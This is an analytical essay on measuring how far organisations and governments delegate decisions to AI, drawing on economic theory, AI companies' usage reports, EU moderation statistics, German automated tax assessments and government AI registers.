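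A value between 0 and 1 has an exact meaning in one case. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models an organisation that takes a weighted average of an AI recommendation and the result of a separately tested method. If AI recommends ordering 1,000 parts, the other method suggests 600, and each has a weight of 0.5, the organisation orders 800. Quantities can be averaged this way, but yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, can't. For those decisions, 0.5 is only a convention, so it would be sensible to publish the rate with several values in place of 0.5.

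### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 paper on organisations, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and both the boss and a subordinate can investigate the options. The boss finds out which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who knows the best project chooses it, but otherwise accepts an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are similar enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, despite having no formal authority.

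The same reasoning gives a better way to set a_i when AI recommends and a person approves. If the AI system always has a proposal, e is 1 and its real authority is 1 − E. Suppose the person who approves the 90 medium-sized decisions investigates one in ten and accepts the rest. Then a_i for these decisions is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the office's delegation rate rises to 98.1% by count and 8.2% by value. Counting only full automation assumes that the approver investigates every case.

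This calculation could still understate the AI system's influence if the approver's investigation is not independent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI advice, notes that an AI system can steer a decision through the options it presents and how it describes the trade-offs. An approver who investigates using only the AI system's summary may reach the same conclusion as the system because of the options and descriptions in that summary.

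It is also hard to infer real authority from how rarely a boss intervenes. Congress seldom punished federal agencies, and political scientists once took this as evidence that it didn't control them. Others replied that agencies afraid of punishment would never give Congress a reason to act, so punishment would also be rare if Congress had perfect control. Likewise, an approver who never rejects an AI system's recommendations may have stopped paying attention, or may have set up the system so well that there is nothing to reject.

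### Discounting for constraints

Political scientists have been measuring delegation for decades, and one of their indices takes into account the limits attached to it. Epstein and O’Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, studied 257 important American laws passed after 1946. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that gave discretion to the executive branch. They then checked for fourteen kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, expiry dates, public hearings and a right of appeal. If r is the share of provisions that delegate and k is the number of kinds of constraint, the law's discretion score is:

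d = r − r × (k / 14)

For example, if a law delegates in 40% of its provisions and contains seven kinds of constraint, its score is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. On average, the laws delegated in 28% of their provisions and contained between four and five kinds of constraint, for a mean score of 0.18. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 scored zero because Congress gave the executive no discretion in any of its 71 major provisions. A 1969 amendment to the military draft scored the maximum of 1.

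The share of provisions that delegated authority stayed roughly constant over the period, while the constraints increased. Executive discretion therefore fell, and someone who tracked only the delegation rate would have missed it. The same could happen with AI, in either direction. A company might let AI make 80% of its purchases for five years while removing the spending cap, the monthly audit and the suppliers' right to appeal to a person. The delegation rate would stay at 80%, but the company would have much less control over purchasing.

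The index has weaknesses as a model for AI statistics. It counts a reporting requirement as much as a veto by Congress, and a minor provision as much as a major power. The coding also depends partly on the reader's judgement, as Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge in their book *Delegating Powers*. Franchino (2023) argues in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* that researchers shouldn't take the validity of the constraint measure for granted, and notes that later work separates constraints on the whole act of delegation from those on particular provisions. For AI, it seems better to publish the delegation rate with a list of the constraints than to combine them into one score.

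### How to weight the decisions

Money is the easiest weight, but it can be misleading. In the example, one of the £100 decisions might be an emergency payment that decides whether a family eats that week. Weighting by the number of people affected would give such decisions more influence. A hospital might weight by the harm a mistake could do, and a planning office by how hard the decision is to reverse. Working time, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use, is available for many jobs but a poor guide to stakes, since signing a contract takes a few seconds.

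One case can also sharply change a value-weighted rate. If the office let AI make one of its ten £1 million decisions, the rate by value would rise from 4.9% to 14%, while the rate by count would barely change.

Small decisions can matter more together than their individual weights suggest. If 900 clerks each make a £100 decision, their mistakes will partly cancel out. If one AI system makes all 900, it may make the same mistake in every one, so the risk could be closer to that of a single £90,000 decision.

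No set of weights avoids all these problems. The office could publish its table, with a separate rate for small, medium and large decisions, and let readers apply their own weights. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with *AI as Normal Technology*, and the disagreement depends on whether delegation levels off in high-stakes work. Separate rates would help show whether it does, while a single average could hide it.

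### Who set the rules for all 1,000?

Someone also decided that AI would handle £100 purchases on its own and that a person would approve £10,000 purchases. That decision isn't among the 1,000, but it determined who made each of them. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a law as a pyramid, with basic choices at the top, such as who qualifies for a public pension, and details at the bottom, such as when to post the cheques. Congress can delegate most of the details and still control the policy. Likewise, if a manager chose the office's limits and can change them, a delegation rate of 94.5% by count may be no cause for concern.

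But suppose the AI system proposed the limits and the manager accepted them without understanding the reasons. One way to account for this is to add the rule as a 1,001st decision, weighted by all the spending it governs, £10.99 million. The delegation rate by value is then 2.5% if people set the rule and 52.5% if AI did, while the rate by count is between 94% and 95% either way. This calculation counts the same money twice, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but it shows that the rate by value can depend heavily on who made a single decision about the rules.

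Ordinary records rarely include decisions like a change to an approval limit. An office probably logs every purchase, but it may record the new limit only in an email or a settings menu. Anyone collecting delegation statistics should ask for the history of these limits as well as the list of purchases.

### Which proposed metrics can be computed today

The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP. Nobody can yet reliably compute these three for a whole economy, although much of the data for some of them already exists.

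For corporate decisions, the denominator is fairly easy to find, because companies listed in the United States have to disclose events such as mergers and changes of chief executive, usually within four business days. They don't have to disclose how much of the decision AI made, and directors might not know. Directors could also disagree about whether AI "mainly" made a decision if it prepared the options, the forecasts and the draft contract while the board voted. If companies cooperated, researchers could estimate the share for a few of them by examining board papers and interviewing directors.

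Unsupervised spending is closer to being measurable, because every payment has an amount and a date. A company that gives its AI agents their own accounts could already calculate the total from its records, provided it logs which payments a person approved. A bank would find this harder, because payments an agent makes with its owner's card may look the same as the owner's. The measure would be more useful as a share of all spending, since the amount can rise just because the company grows.

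AI's share of GDP is the hardest to calculate. National accounts divide income mainly between employees' pay and business profits, with no separate category for AI. Suppose a law firm replaces £1 million of salaries with a £50,000 AI subscription. The AI company's revenue rises by £50,000, and the other £950,000 becomes profit for the law firm or savings for its clients. An estimate based on AI companies' sales would miss that £950,000, but crediting all of it to AI would ignore what the firm's reputation and remaining lawyers contribute. Statisticians can publish AI companies' revenue or data-centre investment as a percentage of GDP, but neither is the figure Kulveit and colleagues want.

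Of the proposed political measures, the complexity of legislation is the easiest to compute because laws are public. However, it is weak evidence of delegation, since laws can become longer and harder to follow without AI. Data on the role of AI in security forces would be more informative, but governments are likely to keep much of it secret.

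## What AI companies' usage records show

AI companies hold the most detailed records of what people delegate to AI agents, because every request an agent makes to a model passes through the companies' servers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released figures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records cover only their own customers and staff, so nobody can calculate a national delegation rate from them. The records do show how much freedom people give agents and how this changes as people get used to them.

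### How closely people supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of the company's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The researchers could not reliably tell which of these calls belonged to the same job. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where they could follow a session from start to finish. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude labelled them.

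According to these labels, 73% of the API tool calls had a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain steps. Only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

The true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. When Anthropic checked a set of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't directing anything. For example, a moderation agent might be checking a customer's message, and Claude could mistake the customer for a supervisor. If only full automation counts, the delegation rate for these tool calls is therefore at least 27%. The 73% figure could also be too low, because staff at the organization using an agent may check its work later, in systems Anthropic can't observe.

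The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible still come to about 8,000 in the sample, and they could heavily affect a rate weighted by stakes. The figure also covers only single actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It doesn't measure whether a company could take the whole job back from the agent, so it is more useful for judging the risk of accidents than the risk of gradual disempowerment.

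In Claude Code, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.

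Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who prefer to give agents more autonomy may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether anyone was watching.

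Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A programmer who picks one of three proposed designs makes a real decision, but Claude chose which designs to offer. A simple count would record this agenda control as human involvement.

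### Do people keep control of the important work?

The API records give some support to both Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to erode human control, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that firms will keep checking high-stakes work. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps, and that complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users.

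A complex task can still have low stakes. Claude also scored the tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups of similar actions scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. This is roughly what *AI as Normal Technology* would predict. But some of the scores are hard to trust. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the calls, so the records contain relatively little of the work in law, medicine or finance, where the dispute matters most.

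### Deployment overhang

Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models in that time. If only the models' abilities limited the length of turns, each release should have caused a jump. Anthropic concluded that there was a significant deployment overhang, meaning that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

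Anthropic also compared these run times with a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the two aren't directly comparable. METR measured how long the tasks would take a person, while the Claude Code records measure how long the agent ran. A fast agent might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

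The overhang is probably real, but its size depends on how many failures people will accept. Few companies would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. A company that needs the agent to succeed 95% of the time can safely hand over only much shorter jobs, so part of the apparent overhang is ordinary caution. The smooth rise could also have come from improvements to Claude Code or users switching to new models at different times.

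The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which is better evidence that autonomy depends on users, because Claude had not become less capable. Anthropic gives two likely reasons for the change: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Where there is an overhang, meaning that AI models can already do more than people delegate to them, people can delegate much more without a new model, simply by changing their settings or habits. Delegation could therefore rise quickly, and tests of the models would not detect the change. This weakens the objection that delegation figures merely confirm, a few years late, what laboratory tests have already shown.

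### Why the automation share fell

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular series of reports on how people use Claude. The Index sorts conversations into five types, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task such as translating a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user returns with short corrections or test results until the task is done. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user develops something with Claude, asks it to check their own work, or uses it to learn.

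In the September 2025 edition, 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. The API share looked like a simple indicator of how much businesses were delegating. Anthropic (2026) then reported in *Learning curves*, the March edition, that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" by February 2026, while augmentation in the app had increased slightly.

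Programmers had been moving from the Claude app to Claude Code, which had come to account for a large share of the API traffic that Anthropic sampled. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. For both reasons, the API data don't show that businesses were taking work back.

In a hypothetical example, the API handles 1,000 requests a day, of which 770 are automated. Programmers then start using Claude Code and add another 1,000 requests. They discuss the code with Claude as they work, so only 400 of the new requests count as automated. The automation share falls from 77% to 58.5%, even though automated requests have risen from 770 to 1,170 and nobody has taken back any work. The share can therefore fall without people delegating less, though some of the real fall may reflect people working more closely with Claude.

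If the people who delegate most move their work from the app to Claude Code, the app's remaining conversations will look more collaborative. The share of delegated conversations also doesn't reflect the size of each job, because a conversation counts once whether the user delegated a paragraph or a week's work.

*Learning curves* shows two measures moving in opposite directions between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's rating of how much autonomy users give Claude rose in the app, while the share of conversations classed as automation fell slightly.

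In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated autonomy on a five-point scale from "none" to "extreme", according to how much Claude decided for itself. Translations and calculations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored highest, because Claude has to choose among many possible versions. A translation can count as fully automated even though it leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. The autonomy scale is probably more useful than a measure of automation for tracking gradual disempowerment, since influence depends on who makes the choices.

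On this scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the app and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times to write a blog post in the app or Cowork, but typically gave only one instruction to produce one in Claude Code.

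Claude Code users choose more capable models more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. When Anthropic compared only conversations using Sonnet, its mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Product design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, even when the model is the same. A company could raise the delegation rate across millions of users by changing a default setting, and few of those users would think they had decided to delegate anything.

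### Experience, pay and optimism

As people gain experience, they seem to delegate more in Claude Code but less in the app. Anthropic found that app users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude, and much less likely to hand it a task outright. Experienced users may have started using other products for the tasks they wanted to delegate. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since early users were often programmers and those who disliked Claude had left. Either way, the finding from Claude Code may not apply to other kinds of work.

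Users also seem to be more involved in better-paid work. In the app and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic notes that users don't contribute less when Claude produces more, which suggests that Claude is helping workers more than replacing them. This supports *AI as Normal Technology*, but the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate most.

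Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to a survey about their work. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job security over the next year. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as other users.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggested asking people whether they feel disempowered. Among the Claude users surveyed, the heaviest delegators would probably be the least likely to say yes. They may be right, since they may be getting more done and earning more. But people can be mistaken about their own skills, and Anthropic acknowledges its data do not rule out skill erosion. The survey also reached only active Claude users.

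### Bigger jobs and more agents at once

OpenAI's agent Codex began as a programming tool, but people increasingly use it for documents, data analysis and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared its use with that of ChatGPT, which people use mainly for conversation. They measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The figures below are for June 2026.

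| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because the few people who use Codex generate far more text with it than other people do with ChatGPT. Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer with an organisational account, but 88.3% for all these engineers together, because the heaviest users account for most of the total. The lower figure is a better guide to how the typical engineer works.

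Neither figure is a delegation rate. An agent may write thousands of tokens to fix a small bug, while a person may make an important decision after reading a one-line answer in ChatGPT. Some Codex use is also just conversation. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of Codex turns used no outside tool, while about 22% of ChatGPT turns used one. The 99.8% figure shows that OpenAI's workers have adopted Codex almost completely, but it doesn't measure how many of their decisions Codex makes.

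Estimates of how much work people hand over at once come closer to measuring delegation. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. Among people with individual accounts, the share who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who made a request of at least one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

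These percentages come from 0.1% of individual accounts, whose owners had all allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They describe what people asked for, so Codex may have failed at some of the tasks. The eight hours also refer to human working time, so the agent may have run for only a few minutes.

Some of the increase could come from people using Codex more often. If one request in a hundred is an eight-hour job, someone who makes 5 requests a month has about a 5% chance of including one, while someone who makes 30 has about a 26% chance. But more frequent use is unlikely to explain the whole increase, and people do seem to have begun giving Codex larger pieces of work. A rough check assumes that everyone makes the same number of requests and that each has the same independent chance of being a large job. On those assumptions, a less than threefold increase in requests would account for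 the whole rise in one-hour jobs, but the rise in eight-hour jobs would require about a fourteenfold increase.

In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of OpenAI's workers had five or more agents running at once, while about two thirds of users outside the company never had more than one running at once. The median OpenAI worker had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Among the top 1%, the agents' combined running time was about 71 hours or more a day. Nobody can follow that much work closely, although a person could still set the goals and check the results.

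Delegation figures might not give enough warning if they are collected too rarely, because delegation can rise sharply within months. In January 2026, OpenAI staff in functions such as legal and recruiting barely used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. An annual survey could have recorded almost no use in these departments one year and almost complete adoption the next. OpenAI is a very unusual employer, with unlimited access to its own models and training sessions to encourage their use, and Johnston and colleagues don't present it as typical.

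### AI writes the code, but people still steer

Google is the clearest example of the difference between adoption and delegation. The company says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Human developers then review it.

AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to figures from the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, and only about one in eight went ahead without one. The share of code written by AI, taken alone, could therefore suggest that engineers had given up more control than they had.

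The share of changes made without a person is closer to a delegation rate than the share of code that AI writes. Its denominator can include changes that people made without any AI, which records of Claude or Codex use leave out. It is also likely to stay informative for longer, because it could increase for years, while the share of code that AI writes can't rise much further.

The 88% covers very different kinds of involvement. An engineer who designed a change and rejected three attempts at it would count as steering, but so might one who typed a single sentence and accepted the result. People may also have reviewed the other 12%, since approving a finished change may not count as steering or contributing. It would help to know how many changes people designed, how many they only requested, and how many they only approved.

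*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures for AI companies, because tests of what models can do may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. One is the capital share of spending on AI research and development, roughly the proportion spent on computing rather than staff. A company could calculate this from its accounts, without using a model to label anything. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model, so it would have to be read alongside figures on who makes the decisions.

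### From usage records to the wider economy

Each company sees only its own part of the market. If a bank moved its customer service from Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic's records would show less delegation and OpenAI's would show more, even though the bank was delegating as much as before. The companies also use different units, so nobody can add their figures together. Anthropic samples individual tool calls, which gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that approves a loan in a single step.

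The companies also have an interest in the results. Anthropic used its findings to argue that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if governments followed this advice, though the argument may well be right, since people who have to approve hundreds of steps tend to stop reading them. Everyone who wrote the Codex study worked for OpenAI, including two academics paid as contractors. Independent researchers would need access to the records, under privacy rules, to check how well the models' labels match what people did.

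Research from outside the companies can fill some of the gaps. *How are AI agents used?* examined public tools for agents, so it doesn't rely on one company's customers, but a list of tools can't show how much authority each user gave an agent. Johnston and colleagues also cite SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents. Its creators found that users made substantial corrections to the agents' work. This is a useful check on the companies' figures, though programmers who share their sessions publicly may be more careful than most.

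None of these records show what happens to the work afterwards. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does not mean they did 50 times as much research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains from AI in writing code had only partly carried through to released software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not increase.

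They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. At that elasticity, if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would use only about 2.5% more AI relative to human work. An elasticity this low means that AI and people mostly do different parts of the job, and that adding AI helps little without more human effort.

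This is fairly reassuring for now, because it suggests that software firms still can't function without people. But the same bottleneck gives firms a reason to remove people from the process. If a company's agents finish in an hour what its staff take a week to review, it could release software much sooner by cutting back on review. Usage records would show some of this as fewer approvals and longer turns. They wouldn't show it if staff kept approving the work but stopped reading it.

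## Official records of automated decisions by governments and online platforms

Some laws and administrative rules require organisations to report every decision of a certain kind, including decisions that people still make themselves, and to state whether a person took part in each one. These reports therefore give a fuller count than AI companies' usage records.

### Moderation decisions in the EU

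The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's post, product listing or account to explain why. The platform sends the user this explanation, called a "statement of reasons", and submits a version without personal data to a public database. Separate fields record whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If a filter flags a video and a moderator decides to remove it, only the detection is automated.

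In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 platforms. The platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated, which is about 1.6 billion decisions in half a year, or more than 100 a second.

The volume of statements has grown since the database opened in late 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) reports that eight large social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the first 100 days, 23.8% of the total. That implies about 15 million statements a day across all platforms, compared with 21 million in 2026.

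The EU-wide share of 43% mostly reflects online shopping. Maynard found in *DSA statements of reasons* that Google Shopping submits the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them about product listings. If Google changed how it labels these decisions, the share could move by tens of percentage points even if no social network changed its practices, so the rates for individual platforms are more useful.

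*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. It compared them with the platforms' periodic transparency reports, which should describe the same decisions.

| Platform | Statements | Automation according to the statements | Reasons for doubt |
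|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | No decisions fully automated | Their reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Its report lists about 90 million more actions taken on its own initiative |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Its report gives a very high rate of full automation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost no automation | It made nearly all the decisions on the day the content appeared |

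These labels largely determine the overall rate. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone account for about 24% of the 630 million decisions. If every decision by Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest was in fact fully automated, the fully automated share would be at least 89%. The true figure is probably in between, but nobody can work it out from the database.

The label "partially automated" causes some of the confusion. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms interpret the three levels of automation differently, and they want the Commission to define them more precisely. Suppose a Pinterest moderator decides that an image breaks the rules, and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. Pinterest could reasonably report one human decision, 10,000 automated ones or 10,000 partially automated ones. Something like this may explain why Pinterest combines human detection with partially automated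 decisions in almost all its statements. It would also fit the median item being about a year old when Pinterest acted on it.

X's omissions are harder to excuse. It submits statements only about illegal content, and its transparency report lists 20.9 million actions under its own terms that are missing from the database. According to *Trading nuance for scale*, researchers noticed in 2023 that X called its moderation entirely manual in the database but acknowledged automated tools in its reports. The mismatch remained two years later. X's transparency report is otherwise among the best of the eight, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of figures.

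All eight platforms, not just X, had substantial inconsistencies between the two sources. YouTube, for example, reported 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative but submitted statements for only about 170,000. The Commission standardised the reports from July 2025 partly to make such checks possible, as it explains in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Requiring platforms to report the same decisions twice has at least exposed how unreliable the automation labels are.

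Even if every label were accurate, the records would omit many decisions, because platforms file a statement when they restrict something but not when they leave it up or recommend it to millions of people. Ranking software probably influences what people read far more than moderation does, and this agenda control produces no statements unless the platform deliberately demotes something. The statements also contain too little information to check a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the format with ten questions about what a good record should preserve, and found that the public fields were not enough to reconstruct a decision. The public version also omits how the user can challenge the decision, although the user's own copy may include it.

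### German tax returns that no official reads

Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to assess a return entirely by machine. A risk filter checks each return against set criteria and sends unusual ones to an official. The software can calculate the tax and issue the assessment for the rest. The share of returns assessed this way is called the *Autofallquote*, or automatic-case rate. It is one of the few official statistics that come close to a delegation rate for a complete government function.

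Each German state runs its own tax offices. Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) gives three years of income tax figures for a state of about 11 million people. The figures in the last two columns are the rate multiplied by the number of cases, so they are approximate.

| Year | Income tax cases | Autofallquote | Assessed without an official | Handled by an official |
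|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.12 million | 12.61% | 520,000 | 3.60 million |
| 2023 | 4.58 million | 12.88% | 590,000 | 3.99 million |
| 2024 | 4.69 million | 15.93% | 747,000 | 3.94 million |

The rate rose by about a quarter in two years, but officials also handled about 340,000 more cases in 2024 than in 2022, so automation did not reduce their existing workload. Software handled roughly 40% of the growth in cases. National staffing fell slightly, from 97,603 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 96,901 in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a written answer to parliament. Three years is too short to establish a trend, and the long-run pressure is towards more automation. Germany's federal auditors, the Bundesrechnungshof, describe tax assessment as a mass procedure in which fewer and fewer staff have to apply complex and fast-changing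 law.

The Autofallquote understates how much the software decides. When the software flags a single item, such as an unusually large travel expense, the official may check only that item and accept the rest. The whole return then counts as handled by an official, even though the software selected what the official checked.

There is a fairly strong case that a high rate of automated decisions under fixed rules takes no influence from citizens. Parliament writes the tax law, and an official who assesses a simple return has almost no discretion about how to apply it. Software that applies the same law to everyone could carry out what voters chose more faithfully than thousands of officials. Some evidence supports this. Auditors in Baden-Württemberg found clearly more errors in rental income when officials had to work without the filter, which could handle only seven properties per taxpayer,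 and they recommended extending automated support (Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, 2020). Taxpayers can also bring in an official by writing an explanation in a free-text field on the return, and they have a month to object to an assessment.

Parliament sets tax rates in public, but the law lets tax authorities keep the filter's criteria secret so that people can't tailor their returns to avoid scrutiny. Voters therefore have little say over whose returns get checked more closely. If an authority replaced the fixed criteria with a model that had learned its own, the officials responsible for the filter might no longer be able to explain how it selects returns, even if the Autofallquote stayed at 16%.

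Control of the filter also depends on how carefully officials check a random sample of returns. The software selects these returns for full examination, and the authorities compare the results with what the filter would have decided. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a state audit report, found that officials had made considerable errors in assessments and had no specific instructions on how thoroughly to check. The auditors therefore could not be sure that national decisions about the filter rested on reliable data. Bavaria's auditors, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, also want officials to handle the random cases much better. An office that automates 90% of its returns but checks a small sample carefully could keep better control of its filter than one that automates 15% and has little idea what the filter misses.

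A 2025 pilot in Kassel, Hesse, went further by sending selected taxpayers an automatic assessment without their having submitted anything, as Pappelbaum reported in *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (2025). An association that helps employees with their taxes supported the idea but warned that some people could lose out. The system is convenient for someone with one job and no unusual expenses, but the tax office now makes the first claim about a person's income, and the person has to notice if a deduction is missing. The Autofallquote doesn't separate these cases from ordinary automated returns, even though the citizen's role has shrunk from making a statement to checking one.

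The German figures are weak evidence of disempowerment. They cover a routine function under published law, with a right of appeal and a workforce that could still take back most of the work. A similar rate of automation for decisions that involve real discretion, such as whether to grant asylum, would be much more worrying.

### Registers that list systems

Most official records of government AI list systems rather than decisions. The largest is the US federal inventory, which listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that total AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

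The growth rate depends on the baseline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports a 69% increase for 2025, which implies that agencies had about 2,130 uses in 2024 rather than 1,757. One agency can also distort the total. NASA's entries rose by roughly 2,260% to 425, which implies it had listed only about 18 a year earlier. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the overall rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and she also cited NASA as a factor.

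In the US federal inventory of AI uses, the category most relevant to delegation is "high-impact" AI, where the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as access to benefits or medical care. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the most high-impact uses, 215 of its 367. The label marks uses where mistakes would be serious, but it doesn't show how much authority the AI has, because a "principal basis" could be a score that an official weighs against other evidence or one that the official always follows. FedScoop also found large differences in how agencies disclose high-impact uses, and most entries in the inventory were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

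The inventory's gaps are largest where gradual disempowerment would matter most. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report to it, so AI that replaced soldiers or analysts would not be counted. Agencies also report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, because the White House budget office (OMB) considers it impracticable to list every use (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). An official's use of a general chatbot to decide applications could therefore have no individual entry. Brookings adds that some entries lack a permanent identifier, so researchers can't always follow a system from one year to the next and might not notice if one that used to advise staff began making the decisions.

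Other countries ask somewhat different questions:

- The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies mainly to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Departments describe in free text how often they use a tool, at what scale, and what staff review.
- The Dutch algorithm register also has a free-text field for human intervention. It includes simple rule-based software as well as AI, which makes it broader than the American inventory.
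- Canada launched a public register in late 2025 with around 400 federal AI systems. It is a useful catalogue of what departments have, but it doesn't count the decisions they make with it.

The UK and Dutch records come closest to describing delegation. But one department might write that a caseworker "considers" a score, and another that a caseworker "remains responsible". A reader can't add these descriptions together, or tell whether either caseworker ever disagrees with the software.

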